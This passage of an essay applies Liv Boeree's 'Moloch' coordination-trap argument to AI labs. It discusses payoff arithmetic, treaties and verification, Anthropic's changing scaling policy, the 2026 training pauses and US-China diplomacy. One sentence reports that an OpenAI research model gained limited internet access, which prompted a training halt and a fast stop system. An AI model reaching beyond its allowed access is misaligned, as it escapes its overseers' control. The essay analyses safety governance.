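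Both kinds of pressure work better against ordinary accidents than against the catastrophes Boeree fears most. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it faces the same bankruptcy whether a disaster does that much damage or a hundred times as much, and the public bears the rest. The labs' own *L* may therefore be below 3.1 even when the loss to everyone else is far higher.

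## Boeree's remedies and what has become of them

Boeree told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that there are two ways out of a Moloch trap. People can change the rules so that the harmful move no longer gives an advantage, or the players can see where they are all heading and accept a short-term loss to avoid it. For something as big as the news media, she said, "both of them seem equally impossible, frankly." Still, she believes people have escaped such traps before, and her proposals for AI draw on both approaches.

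### What each remedy would have to achieve

In the illustration with four competitors, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, so a competitor gains 2 by making the harmful move, whatever the others do. A remedy has to remove that gain.

In her TED talk, according to Video Highlight's summary, Boeree suggests that AI companies should compete on security and on their dedication to alignment research. In such a race to the top, a careful company gains something extra, such as customers or good recruits, and caution becomes the better choice once the extra is worth more than 2. Spencer Greenberg gave her the example of Apple, which wins goodwill by protecting its users' privacy. He added that this is easy for Apple, because privacy hurts its competitors' business more than its own. The approach also depends on what buyers can see. A customer notices when an AI agent deletes the wrong files, but can't tell whether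 the same company's next model could help someone make a pathogen.

Treaties and laws work by punishing the harmful move. If violators face a penalty *p* and the authorities catch them with probability *q*, the average penalty for cheating is *qp*, which must be more than 2. Boeree cites as one precedent the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The chemicals were cheap and worked well, so in theory, she said, countries should have found it too hard to give them up together. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, which gave them a reason to take part.

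Verification raises *q*. If inspectors catch one violator in four, the penalty has to be above 8, but if they catch four in five, it only has to be above 2.5. Boeree is excited about zero-knowledge protocols, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related techniques to show that an object is a nuclear weapon while keeping its design secret. An AI company might similarly prove that a particular model passed a test without handing over the model. Proving that the company has no other, untested model would be much harder.

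Verification alone leaves the advantage of 2 in place, so it must be combined with a penalty or an agreement that lapses when somebody breaks it. Boeree also wondered whether near-perfect information about an opponent's weapons would make a nuclear stand-off more volatile. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman raises the same worry about AI.

Cultural change alters what the players care about. If a competitor cares about each rival's loss *w* times as much as its own, the harmful move is worth 2 − 3*w* to it, and it will hold back if *w* is above two thirds. On Scott Alexander's lake the threshold is only about 0.3, because each farmer's waste harms 999 others. Boeree called this bottom-up route one of the most promising, and cited the spread of the beliefs that slavery is wrong and that animals matter. She also praised gossip, through which a community learns who is behaving selfishly.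 But gossip works only when people can see what their neighbours are doing, and AI companies do much of their work in secret.

### Willing leaders and the price of restraint

According to Video Highlight's summary of the TED talk, Boeree says in the part about AI that smart regulation may help but that the players themselves have the most influence, and she asks for leaders who will sacrifice their own success for the greater good.

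One commenter on Boeree's forum post, who warned that leaders might lose their jobs for showing restraint, liked the talk but found this part speculative. The commenter wanted to reduce what companies lose by showing restraint so that they can compete on safety, instead of telling them to.

Boeree herself has given the objection some support. In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), she said that labs which hold back a product risk losing engineers who want to work on the latest and best models. A chief executive who survived an angry investor might therefore still lose the staff needed to build anything.

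The best reply is that leaders can reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint as well as accept it. A chief executive can lobby for a law that binds every lab, or publish enough about the company's precautions that rivals no longer have to guess. Neither step means falling far behind, so a leader could take both and keep the job. A leader who did not care about safety would take neither, so willingness still matters. On Clearer Thinking, Boeree asked for players who feel some responsibility and for enforcement that makes sure selfless behaviour is rewarded.

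### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was about a month old when Boeree gave her talk in October 2023. According to the automatic summary under her forum post, she presented the policy as a step in the right direction but called for much more leadership.

Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree, and it required much stronger security and testing. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind.

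This changed the incentives inside the company, since anyone who wanted a bigger model first had to get the safety work done. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said it hoped to start a "race to the top" if other labs adopted the same standard. It added in a footnote to the policy that it would not be acceptable for its language models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did.

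But the promise had exceptions. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

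Part of the plan worked. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have started to require them. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. But a company can publish a framework without slowing down, so such imitation is weak evidence of a race to the top.

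Grades for the companies' conduct are less encouraging. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but had gradually reversed those bans. In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index's grading penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls.

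On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause. It kept its level 3 protections. Stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt them on its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", which is close to what Boeree means by Moloch. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The policy acknowledges that this has not happened yet. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

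Some of Anthropic's reasons have little to do with competitors. It found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have had the same problems, but it could have spent years solving them.

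Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he believes meeting the old requirements could have meant pausing for years, and that he finds it implausible that the other developers would have done the same. He also says he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's own explanation and harder still with Boeree's. If he means that some developers would keep racing even with a guarantee that everyone else would stop, then those developers are not trapped, and reassuring them would not slow them down.

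Anthropic replaced the old promise with promises that depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. Anthropic's July 2026 version of the policy, the fourth revision since February, still has an appendix on competitors.

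Conditional promises make sense in a stag hunt, but one close rival is enough to release Anthropic from the first promise, and one careless rival is enough to release it from the second. Anthropic also admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if its competitors are careful or far behind. As a result, the strict safeguards no longer stay in place when nobody knows what the competitors are doing.

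Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Their sharpest criticism is that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

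Others have been much harsher. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. *AISN #86* (Center for AI Safety, November 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

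The signatories hold Anthropic responsible for choices that Boeree would blame largely on Moloch. Competition may explain why the company would not pause alone for years, but not why so many people thought it had promised to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is to blame for that impression.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most capable models in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

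Anthropic acted without an accident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It will not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

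These decisions count against the strictest version of Boeree's argument, in which no company can slow down alone. They also answer part of the commenter's objection, because neither Amodei nor OpenAI's Sam Altman lost his job over them. But the sacrifice may have been small. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it need not lose six weeks of progress.

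Six weeks of work on security could be useful even if the next model is hardly any later. But the estimate suggests that companies will accept delays that barely set them back, which is almost no evidence of whether they would accept one that let a rival overtake them.

### Agreements between governments

By November 2025 Boeree was putting more weight on governments. On The Last Invention she said she wished people would put far more energy into diplomacy between the United States and China. She would prefer the United States to win the race if there were no alternative, but she doubted that anyone could win it under current conditions. She also called herself a "wisdom accelerator", meaning that she thought societies should first agree on what they value, then build institutions around those values to steer the technology.

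Some diplomacy has followed. Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents after a summit that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

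Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so several of the strongest competitors can carry on as before.

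People inside the labs want more than this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees, including senior staff at the major Western labs, had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. One would expect such a request from people who feel trapped, although employees do not decide what their companies do.

Boeree's model for an agreement is nuclear disarmament. She said the number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from a peak of more than 60,000 to about 13,000 by 2023. She credits treaties under which each side disarmed a step at a time and showed the other how it was doing so. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each of them to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Missile silos, submarines in port and bombers are visible by satellite. The two sides also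 exchanged lists of what they had and where they kept it, shared data from missile tests, and let inspectors visit at short notice.

The treaties deserve somewhat less credit than she gives them. The Cold War was ending, so each side had less to gain from its weapons. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also announced, one after the other, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and they did so without inspections.

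Even so, inspectors could check compliance with the 1991 treaty because it set a numerical limit on large objects. The Paris Call sets no numerical limit, and "human control" cannot be counted. Satellites can find the data centres where companies train AI, but their images do not show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An agreement that limited training would need inspectors, or something like Boeree's zero-knowledge protocols, to verify what the chips are doing.

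The incident channel requires much less, and it has a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.
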